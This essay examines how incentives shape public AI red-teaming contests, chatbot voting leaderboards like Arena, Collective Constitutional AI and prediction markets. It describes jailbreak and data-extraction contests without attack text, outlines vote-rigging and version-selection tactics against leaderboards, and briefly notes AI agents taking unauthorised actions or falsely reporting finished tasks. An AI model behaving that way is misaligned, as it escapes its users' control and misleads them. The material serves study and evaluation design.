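The effect of more specific instructions depended on the risk. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 percent with the broadest wording to 12.5 percent with the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 percent with the most specific wording. Feffer and colleagues estimate that switching the area of risk typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as switching the model (1.31). They conclude that the range of harms an exercise covers is largely a design decision, and that organisers should publish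 their instructions with their results.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Of the five original sets of instructions, two contained examples and two contained definitions, including one that had both. The difference Feffer and colleagues attribute to examples could come from something else those two sets had in common. The results for areas of risk are firmer, because the researchers varied those deliberately and the main patterns held when they repeated the work with a more advanced model.

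The simulations also left out incentives, since prize money has no obvious equivalent for an AI attacker. They can't show whether people would respond to instructions the same way, or whether a large prize would outweigh an unhelpful description. At DEF CON in 2023, the wording and point value of each task changed together, so comparing conversation counts can't separate their effects. An organiser could separate them by giving everyone the same tasks and randomly varying the points between participants.

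Interviews with practitioners suggest that instructions influence humans too. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a list of known harms helps testers recognise a problem, but that people rely on the list even when they are free to go beyond it. Another preferred open instructions because participants might find harms nobody had considered. An organiser who wants both benefits could reserve some prize money for findings outside the list.

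### Whose concerns should count?

Singh and colleagues ask whether public red-teaming protects the public or uses it as a resource. Drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three events, they argue that participants usually test systems that companies have already built, and have little say in what the companies build or which harms they treat as important. They want exercises to start from people's everyday experiences of harm. At an event in Greenwood, for example, a participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies beneath a reservoir, and the model could not answer. A contest with a fixed list of harms might have no category for that complaint.

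Organisers reply that public exercises can find more kinds of failure because they bring in more kinds of people. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, drawing on three 2024 events run by organisations that several of them worked for. They argue that company teams are often too uniform and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm. They also argue that working with a public body helps civil society keep a say in how AI develops.

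Their first example was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers, working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked participants to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. NIST had chosen these scenarios, so a participant whose main worry was, say, unfair treatment by a landlord's AI had nowhere to report it.

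The organisers then chose testers for a second event, at a security conference in October 2024, from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues describe this group as broad in background, culture and discipline, but give no figures comparing it with the original 457. People who scored well on the first event's tasks may not be the ones who would notice a harm those tasks left out. At the second event, participants tested systems from four companies or developers and, unusually, also assessed whether the official list of risks was useful for testing.

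The Singapore challenge came closer to using participants' own concerns, because partner institutes helped develop its method for finding harms specific to their languages and cultures. But annotators still decided which reports counted.

A contest can therefore be broad without benefiting the public. An organiser can recruit people from many countries and collect hundreds of kinds of failure, but still leave every decision about those failures to the developer. Some hired red-teamers told Singh and colleagues that they never learned what companies had done with their findings. Participants who care more about fixing a problem than about winning might value points less than a public reply to each accepted report saying whether the developer has changed anything.

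## Time limits and rewards for speed

A red-teamer with 50 minutes is likely to look for different failures from one with two weeks, even if the tasks and prizes are the same. If the organiser caps each session, people have reason to stick to familiar approaches, because a new one may leave them with nothing when time runs out. A closing date for the whole event gives them time to explore, but if rivals' work is visible, they can also wait and copy it just before the end. A bonus for being first removes the advantage of waiting, but it encourages people to submit before they have checked their work. Forecasting platforms that average scores over time offer a mild version of this bonus, since an early forecast counts for longer.

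The contests below tested AI systems. The controlled experiments on time pressure did not: they used gambles and games about sharing money.

### Sessions of a minute, an hour or two weeks

At DEF CON in 2023, participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and chose which to attempt. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the tasks ranged from beginner level, such as getting a model to invent geography, to expert level, such as showing that its answers differed between languages. A man with 20 years' experience of hacking contests said he struggled. A doctoral student who did the slower work of comparing models' answers in English and German finished in the top ten, but it is unclear how many of the student's points came from those comparisons.

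People could also queue for another session. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, one student entered five times and produced two of the four winning scores. Returning participants already know which tasks are quick, so repeat entry probably favours known approaches even more than a single session does.

Some public games are much faster. LMSYS, the research group that created the chatbot voting site Chatbot Arena, introduced a game called Bad Words in *RedTeam Arena* (2024). Players try to make a language model say a particular rude phrase. According to the project's code page, also titled *RedTeam Arena*, each round lasts 60 seconds and the game picks both the model and the phrase at random, so players can't choose the easiest targets.

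The game ranks players with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. It treats each round as a match between the player and the combination of model and phrase:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(model rating + phrase rating − player rating)).

If a player's chance of success is *p*, a win raises their rating in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a loss lowers it in proportion to *p*. Beating a combination with a 20 percent chance of success therefore earns four times as much as beating one with an 80 percent chance. A player whose rating is accurate can expect no net gain or loss from either, so choosing easy rounds does not help them climb the leaderboard. But a success after five seconds counts the same as one after 59, and a player who needs two minutes loses. The rating therefore measures only what people can do in one minute, and failures that take longer to bring out never appear.

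Other exercises allow far more time. Feffer and colleagues report time limits for human testers ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks in the appendix to their review of red-teaming instructions. They classify only nine exercises by length: two took less than an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks. One organiser capped each message at 30 words, and another gave no points to anyone who needed more than a set number of exchanges. Feffer and colleagues argue that such limits narrow the range of risks an exercise covers, but they did not test this.

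### Several quick tasks or one slow one

*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* distinguishes a time limit on each task, as in Bad Words, from a limit on a set of tasks, as at DEF CON. It describes an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues in which people with one limit for a set of tasks spent more time on the harder ones. In a contest, points may give people a reason to spend more time on the easier tasks instead.

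Suppose a player has 50 minutes. A quick task takes 10 minutes, pays 20 points and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A slow task takes the whole session and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Five quick tasks bring an expected

5 × 20 × 0.8 = 80 points.

The table shows what the slow task brings at different prices:

| Points for the slow task | Ratio to a quick task | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
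| 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 200 | 10 | 80 |
| 300 | 15 | 120 |

The slow task is worth attempting only if it earns more than ten times as many points as a quick one. In general, the ratio of points must exceed the number of quick tasks that fit into the session, multiplied by their chance of success and divided by the slow task's chance of success. The DEF CON tasks that KQED described were worth 20 and 50 points, a ratio of 2.5. Nobody published how long each one took, so their break-even ratio is unknown, but at 2.5 a player facing tasks like those in the example would have ignored the slow one.

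A longer session doesn't necessarily lead players to attempt slow tasks. With 100 minutes and an unlimited supply of quick tasks, the player can expect 160 points from ten quick tasks, or 100 from five quick tasks and a 50-point slow one. But if the board has only five quick tasks and each earns points only once, she will finish them in 50 minutes and spend the rest of her time on the slow one. An organiser who wants difficult findings can award more points for them, or make the session longer than the quick tasks take.

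A prize for the highest score can make the slow task the better choice, even when its expected score is lower. Suppose the slow task is worth 150 points and the player thinks she needs more than 100 to win. Five quick tasks can't earn more than 100, so she has no chance of winning with them and a 40 percent chance with the slow task.

### Paying whoever is first

*Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship* describes a 2024 contest in which the AI security company Gray Swan AI offered $40,000 in prizes for breaking the safety rules of 25 unnamed models. The first person to make each model comply with three harmful requests would win $1,000, or $2,000 if the model was one of the last five unbroken. Another $1,000 would go to each of the ten people who broke the most models, with ties decided by time.

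The higher bounty gave people some reason to persist with the hardest models. Each participant saw the models in a different random order, which should have stopped everyone from attacking the same one first. The contest had no fixed closing date and would end once a set number of people had broken every model. But everyone had to start at 10 a.m. Pacific time on a Saturday, which was 1 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing, so a prize for being first would partly reward people for living in a convenient time zone.

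A bonus for speed can also lower the quality of reports. Suppose a red-teamer has found a failure that judges would accept with a probability of 60 percent. Two more hours of testing would raise this to 90 percent, but there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will submit a valid report of the same failure in the meantime. If only the first valid report earns $1,000, her expected winnings are

submit now: 0.6 × $1,000 = $600

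test for two more hours: 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $450.

She should submit now, so the judges will receive a weaker report. Testing further would earn her more only if the rival's chance of submitting first were below one in three. The organiser could instead split the money among all valid reports from the same day. She would then expect $450 from submitting at once and $675 from testing further, because the rival would take the same share either way.

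Without a speed bonus, people who know the closing date may hold back good findings until just before it, so that rivals have no time to copy them. Organisers can reduce this incentive by keeping submissions secret until the end, but then they cannot tell participants which failures others have already reported, and several people may spend days on the same one.

### Ten days of first successes

Timing data from contests are easy to misread. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges, which involved extracting protected data from AI systems or making them misjudge something. The table shows how long these 217 took to reach their first success, measured from two starting points:

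| Time to first success | From the start of the event | From opening their first challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 40 | 158 |
| 1–2 hours | 11 | 15 |
| 2–6 hours | 37 | 21 |
| 6–12 hours | 18 | 5 |
| 12–24 hours | 43 | 7 |
| Over 24 hours | 68 | 11 |
| Median | 13.6 hours | About 19 minutes |

The first column largely shows when people joined. By that measure, 68 people took more than a day, but only 11 did by the other, so most of those who seemed slow had started late. Bozdemir and colleagues at one point interpret the column's long tail as a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers, though they also acknowledge that the measure reflects availability and time zones.

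At most 40 people could have won a prize for succeeding within the event's first hour. Another 118 began later but succeeded within an hour of opening a challenge.

The second column doesn't measure difficulty alone either, because the clock kept running if someone opened a challenge and went to bed. The figures also leave out the 287 registrants who never solved anything, some of whom may have tried for hours. And they reflect an easy start, since 213 of the 217 people included solved the introductory challenge. The final challenge was much harder. Of the 170 people who opened it, 96 had not solved it when the event closed. All but one of the 74 who solved it had solved at least ten challenges in total. A 50-minute session would have been enough for most people's first success, but a contest of such sessions might have missed most solutions to the final challenge. Bozdemir and colleagues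 don't report how long those took.

### Experiments on deciding quickly

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people shared more money when they had to decide quickly. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of their experiments on cooperation in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, the largest controlled test of time pressure on a moral choice. Each player received about $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among four players. Some had to decide within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

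In the replication, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, they had contributed 8.6 points more. But 65.9 percent of the people under time pressure in the replication missed the limit, so it is better evidence about the effect of telling people to hurry than about the effect of making them hurry.

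When Bouwmeester and colleagues left out everyone who broke the time rules, people under time pressure appeared to contribute 10.37 points more, a gap they attribute to selection. Suppose half of all people are quick and always give 60 percent of their money, while the other half are slow and always give 40 percent. The average is 50 percent with or without a time limit. If researchers drop the slow people from the time-pressure group only, its average rises to 60 percent, and the limit seems to have made people more generous. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* shows that ignoring people who miss the deadline can also greatly change conclusions about risky decisions. A contest that analyses only reports finished in time has the same problem.

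Other work on generosity mostly agrees with the replication. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) combined earlier experiments, added a new one, and found no overall effect of encouraging people to follow their intuition. However, *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports more cooperation under time pressure in an experiment designed to get people to answer on time. That design fixes a weakness of the replication, but one positive result is not enough to show that hurrying makes people more cooperative.

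Time pressure seems to affect risky choices, but not in a consistent direction. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* pooled 213 effects from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure made people take more risks in 38.5 percent of the results and fewer in 61.5 percent. The meta-analysis attributes much of this disagreement to the kind of time limit, how noticeable and severe the possible losses were, and how vulnerable people were to them.

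*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the US and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount of money and a 50–50 gamble, either within 7 seconds or after a forced wait of 7 or 20 seconds. Few missed the limit, so selection is less of a concern. When participants stood to win money, they chose the gamble 61 percent of the time under time pressure and 67 percent after a wait. When they stood to lose money, they chose it 53 percent of the time under time pressure and 46 percent after a wait.

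One of the experiments also included people with no time rule. For losses, they gambled about 45 percent of the time, as often as people under time pressure, while those who had to wait gambled 39.5 percent of the time. The difference therefore came from the forced wait rather than the time limit. An organiser who wants more careful answers may get little from removing a time limit and more from making people pause. For gains, the experiment found no difference between time pressure and waiting.

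Wegier and Spaniol (2015) found in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* that time pressure made people take fewer risks to avoid a loss when they read a description of the odds, but made no difference when they had learned the odds by experience. People who judge AI catastrophe have only descriptions, so time pressure may shift their answers, but these studies don't show in which direction.

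None of these experiments scored people on the accuracy of a stated probability. In the closest task, from one of Kirchler and colleagues' experiments, people judged their odds of drawing a winning jellybean. The researchers included it to check whether their time rules made people think more or less intuitively, not to test forecasting.

Kirchler and colleagues found that choices were less consistent under time pressure. If the same is true of forecasts, a time limit would hurt individual forecasts more than the crowd's average, because independent errors largely cancel out when averaged. The errors would not cancel out if people short of time all fell back on the same well-known estimate.

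### A trial of time limits

None of the AI red-teaming contests or forecasting tournaments described here randomly assigned people different time limits. Feffer and colleagues' simulations varied the instructions but kept resource limits fixed.

A red-teaming organiser could run such a trial within an ordinary contest. Everyone would test the same models on the same tasks for the same points, and judges would not know how long each person had worked. People with more time will find more, so the organiser should compare equal amounts of total work. For example, 60 people with three hours each and 216 people with 50 minutes each would each provide 180 hours of work as a group. The organiser could then count how many different kinds of failure each group found, how serious they were and how many were confirmed on checking. The comparison should include everyone assigned to a group, even those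 who left early or submitted nothing.

A trial large enough to detect moderate effects is feasible. The organiser would need about 390 independent reports from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 42 to 52 percent. In practice they would need more, because one person's reports tend to resemble each other, but DEF CON drew more than 2,000 people in 2023. The organiser could also give a randomly chosen half of each group a bonus for being first, which would show whether the bonus changes what people find or only when they report it.

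The organiser could randomly assign forecasters to have five minutes per question, no time limit, or a compulsory wait before answering. Their answers to questions about AI that resolve within a few months would show which rule makes people more accurate. The same people could also estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody could score those estimates yet, but a difference between the groups would show how much the estimates depend on the time allowed.

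## Voting games that collect preferences about AI

Organisers of voting games can't reward accuracy as forecasting tournaments do, because no outcome can show that a preference is wrong. The result therefore depends heavily on who votes, which options they see and what they gain from voting. Organisers can use schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum to pay people for opinions that nobody can verify, but the two largest games pay their players nothing. People play out of curiosity or, in games that compare chatbots, because they want an answer.

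One game is about driverless cars and the other about everyday chatbot answers. Neither covers catastrophic risks from AI, but an organiser who put AI policies to a public vote would face the same design choices.

### Thirteen crashes, two options each

The Moral Machine is an online game built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In each of its 13 dilemmas, a driverless car will kill someone whatever it does, and the player chooses which of two groups should die. The groups may differ in size, age, sex, fitness and social status. At the end, players see whom they tended to save and how they compare with others, and they can share the results online. The game went viral, and *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

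*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used an earlier version of the data, which contained about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people. That is an average of 14 choices each, barely more than one session. Coverage was uneven across countries. MIT News reported that 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses each, so roughly 100 others supplied fewer.

With 40 million independent decisions, the margin of error from chance would be less than 0.02 percentage points. But as Inside Science reported, the players were volunteers with internet access, and the researchers warned that they might not represent people in general. If people who enjoy such games differ from other people by five percentage points, collecting another 40 million decisions from similar players would not reduce that error.

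The two-option format may have distorted the results even more. Inside Science reported that players' choices made homeless people about 40 percent more likely to die than executives. But players had no way to say that social status shouldn't matter, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the public wants cars to take it into account. Paulo and Bigman write that many people prefer to treat the potential victims equally when they have that option. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) also warns that leaving out neutral options may exaggerate some preferences.

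Suppose 900 of 1,000 players think a self-driving car should ignore people's sex, and the other 100 want it to save women. If the game makes everyone choose between a man and a woman, perhaps 540 of the 900 will save the woman, as will the other 100. The game will record 64 percent support for saving women, although only 10 percent of players want cars to follow that rule.

Adding a third option creates new difficulties. Paulo and Bigman point out that "equal" treatment can mean several things, such as a car choosing at random or always saving the larger group regardless of who is in it. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared two-option dilemmas with versions that added a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. The researchers treated the most popular option as the human preference, but with four options, it could have the support of little more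 than a quarter of voters. Their two experiments also had only 31 participants in total, too few to represent the public.

People's answers also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew, but the gap between perspectives rarely closed completely. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* tested perspective and other features in seven studies, with more than 12,000 decisions from people in the US and Denmark. An organiser asking about AI policy would similarly have to choose whether to address voters as users of a system, people it might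 harm, or neutral judges.

These problems matter more if someone uses the votes to make rules. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the game's original purpose was only to describe people's preferences, but a team that included some of its creators proposed using the data to automate decisions. The paper objects that this proposal treats survey answers as a stand-in for moral facts. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines one such proposal, which combines players' preferences into a single set of weights and has the car choose the option with the highest score.

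If the weights are a simple average, players have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly favours pedestrians could save them in every dilemma, even when more passengers would die, to pull the average in that direction. People playing for fun have little reason to do this, but they might if they knew their votes would control real cars.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known voting game about AI models. As on the French site compar:IA, visitors vote on answers from two unnamed models. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and people can vote as often as they like. Arena (2026) announced that by June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

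Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

chance that voters prefer A = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

Arena rescales these strengths so that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose only two models exist, and A has won 64 of 100 votes. The rating gap that best fits these votes is

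400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 points.

If the next voter prefers B, the gap falls to

400 × log₁₀(64/37) ≈ 95 points.

If A had instead won 6,400 of 10,000 votes, one more vote for B would reduce the gap by only about 0.05 points.

Arena finds the set of model ratings that best fits all the votes. It can therefore compare models that have never faced each other, and a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. But a vote between models B and C can change model A's rating. If C starts losing to B, for example, A's earlier wins over C count for less.

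The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the top model won 58 percent of its votes against the model in 20th place. By the formula above, they were about 56 points apart, an average of three per place, so a small advantage can move a model up several places.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena ranks models rather than voters, so most voters have little to gain by misreporting their preferences. The companies that make the models have much more at stake, because customers and investors pay attention to the ranking. The companies also choose which models to enter.

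*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions under code names and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate image leaderboard.

Even if all the versions are identical, choosing the best score is an advantage, because different people vote on each one and some get lucky. The table gives a rough estimate of how many points the luckiest copy would gain on average. It assumes that the copies face evenly matched opponents and that nobody declares a tie:

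| Identical copies | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

As a test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but a company still benefits if it can publish the better of two noisy scores.

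The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. In one place, Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, and in another they put the gain from 20 versions at about 50. LMArena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them. But neighbouring models are three points apart on average, so even 11 points could move a model up three or four places near the top.

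LMArena also pointed out that any gain from luck disappears as new people vote on the released model. More votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a version that suits Arena's voters, because those voters do prefer it. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's other users. But companies can also tailor an entry to the voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

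Companies also receive conversations from the site and can use them for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that an AI judge had scored this test, which has only 500 questions, so the result did not show that the model would do better with Arena's human voters.

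Another dispute was largely about definitions. LMArena objected to the claim that open-source models received less than 9 percent of the site's data, and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. But the lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimated that another 29.7 percent went to models that anyone can download the weights of but that are not fully open source. Together, the two estimates come to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

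Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue was $100 million.

### The present rules and a possible remedy

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and suggested limiting each company to three versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies can still test several unreleased versions, subject to the site's capacity, and receive the results privately. If they later release one of these versions, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the version that best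 suits Arena's voters. The site has also published a list of retired models, which partly meets another of the researchers' requests.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each company must rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks two identical copies of a model before seeing any votes, and they then score 1,052 and 1,069, as Singh and colleagues' copies did. If the company ranked the higher-scoring copy first, both keep their scores. Otherwise, both get 1,052. Since either order is equally likely, the company's best score averages 1,060.5, the same as it could expect from a single copy. In more complicated cases, Hays and colleagues prove only that the possible gain from extra copies is small and shrinks as votes accumulate.

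### Votes meant to change the ranking

People who want a particular model to win can also vote strategically. Just as fixed options shaped the results of the Moral Machine, the list of competitors can shape the results of a leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues explain this by comparing Bradley-Terry ratings to the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

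Suppose a model earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another model. If five voters prefer model A to model B and five prefer B to A, each model has five points. A third model, C, is then added. A's supporters rank the models A, C, B, while B's supporters rank them B, A, C. A now has 15 points and B has 10, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A company could therefore help its main model by entering another one that tends to beat a rival.

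Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes to test how strategic votes, extra models and requests chosen to favour one model affect rankings. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. Changing less than 2 percent of the votes was often enough to move a model up two or three places. A few honest votes can be just as decisive when models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing the most influential 0.003 percent of votes, or three in every 100,000, can change the top of a ranking.

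*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that rigging Chatbot Arena, a large leaderboard, would take roughly a thousand votes, based on an offline copy of the site. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that hundreds could be enough to improve a model's rank in a simulation with 1.7 million past votes. Both teams informed or worked with the site's operators, whose defences include bot detection and limits on how quickly people can vote. These simulations don't show that anyone has rigged the live ranking. Arena now has many more votes, which makes established ratings harder to move, but a new model can join the leaderboard with about 1,000 votes, so its rating is more vulnerable.

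### Who votes, and what they can judge

A ranking based on sincere votes can still mislead if the voters differ from the people who will use it. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. They recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, and adjusted the results to match census figures.

Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. This model would rank higher on a voting site that attracts mostly young people than among the whole public. Arena can't correct for such differences unless it knows who its voters are.

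Participants also had trouble telling the models apart on safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better overall, only 10 percent of answers were ties, compared with 65 percent for trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or ordinary conversations about health, sport and cooking may have given people little to judge. Either way, a high rank for everyday answers is weak evidence that a model is safe. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing safety with conversations designed to raise difficult issues.

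Arena now also measures some safety problems without asking people which answer they prefer. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced an index in October that measures how AI agents behave in real use, including whether they take unauthorised actions or falsely report finishing a task.

The way a site collects votes also affects them. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena estimated both biases and adjusted the ratings before adding the votes to its leaderboards in May. It could do this because it knew where each answer had appeared and which model came before it, but correcting for a voter's loyalty to a company would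 be much harder.

### Asking a sample of the public to write the rules

In a voting game, people can choose only from what the organiser or the models offer. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that let participants propose the options themselves. In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults how an AI should behave. They chose the sample to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could write their own rules and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The exercise had no points or leaderboard.

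Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per rule. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers then used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model to follow the resulting list. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's list put more emphasis on objective, balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. A vote between two company drafts could have missed both concerns.

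*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) judges that the model trained on the public's rules performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's, but warns that the majority still decides. A representative sample doesn't solve this, because a group making up 2 percent of the population will have about 20 people among 1,000 participants. If the other 980 don't share its concern, its rule will fail. An organiser could reserve some rules for proposals with strong support in a particular group, but would have to decide which groups qualify.

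The organisers also kept considerable power because they rewrote the proposals and trained the model. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way followed each rule. Participants could therefore influence the rules without knowing how much this affected the AI.

The exercise differed from the Moral Machine in its sample, questions and voting method, so we can't attribute the difference in responses to the absence of a game. None of the voting studies described here randomly gave some people points or a public profile and compared their votes with other people's. The Moral Machine could easily have tested one form of visibility by telling a random half of its players at the start that they could share their results. If those players saved more children or fewer executives than the rest, some of the recorded preferences would reflect how people wanted to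 appear to their friends.

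## Prediction markets compared with games

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance can expect to make 10 cents by buying a contract for 30 cents, and such purchases push the price up. Observers therefore read the price as a probability. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from elections, foreign affairs and sport, but one experiment on manipulation included many questions about AI.

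### From a trade to a probability

Some exchanges match buyers with sellers, which works badly when few people want to trade. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, lets even one person trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a version based on the log score. Anyone can replace the market's current probability with their own. Once the answer is known, they receive the score for their new probability minus the score for the old one:

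profit = *b* × ln(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability of the actual outcome).

The number *b*, called the liquidity, sets how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose *b* is $100 and a trader moves the price from 5 to 10 percent. Her profit is

if the event happens: 100 × ln(0.10/0.05) = $69.3

if it doesn't: 100 × ln(0.90/0.95) = −$5.4.

On screen, she would simply buy about 75 contracts for a total of $5.4. The table shows how much she can expect to make from different trades if she believes the probability is 10 percent:

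| She moves the price from 5 percent to | Profit if it happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $33.6 | −$2.1 | $1.4 |
| 10 percent | $69.3 | −$5.4 | $2.1 |
| 15 percent | $109.9 | −$11.1 | $1.0 |
| 20 percent | $138.6 | −$17.2 | −$1.6 |

A trader expects the highest score when she moves the price to exactly what she believes, because the log score is a proper scoring rule. Subtracting the previous trader's score doesn't change this, because she can't affect that score.

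The subtraction also means that copying the crowd earns nothing, whereas a Metaculus user can earn Peer points by doing so. It limits the organiser's costs too, because each trader's payment cancels part of the previous one. A market that starts at 50 percent with *b* at $100 can cost the organiser at most $69.3, however many people trade. But traders can win only that subsidy and one another's losses. If a question starts at 5 percent and that figure is right, even traders who learned the answer in advance could expect to share only about $20. An organiser who wants serious research on a rare event therefore needs a much larger *b*.

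Honest trading is guaranteed to be best only for someone who trades once. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that a trader who can return later may bluff. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 10 percent first pushes the price down from 5 to 2 percent. Another trader takes this as evidence of a lower probability and moves the price to 1 percent, and the first trader then raises it to 10 percent. Her expected profit is $8.1, compared with $2.1 for trading honestly. But if the other trader isn't fooled and moves the price to 10 percent before she does, her expected loss is $6.4.

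### Real money and play money

Many organisers can't use real money, because gambling laws forbid it or because they don't want employees to risk their wages. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested how much accuracy they lose by using play money. They compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they didn't. They also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human participants:

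| Forecast | Average error | Contest rank after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.439 | 12th |
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.436 | 11th |
| Average of the contestants | 0.443 | 39th |

The error is the probability a market gave to the losing team, so lower is better. Chance could explain the difference between the two markets. Servan-Schreiber, a co-founder of NewsFutures, had a stake in this result, but the prices and scores were easy to check.

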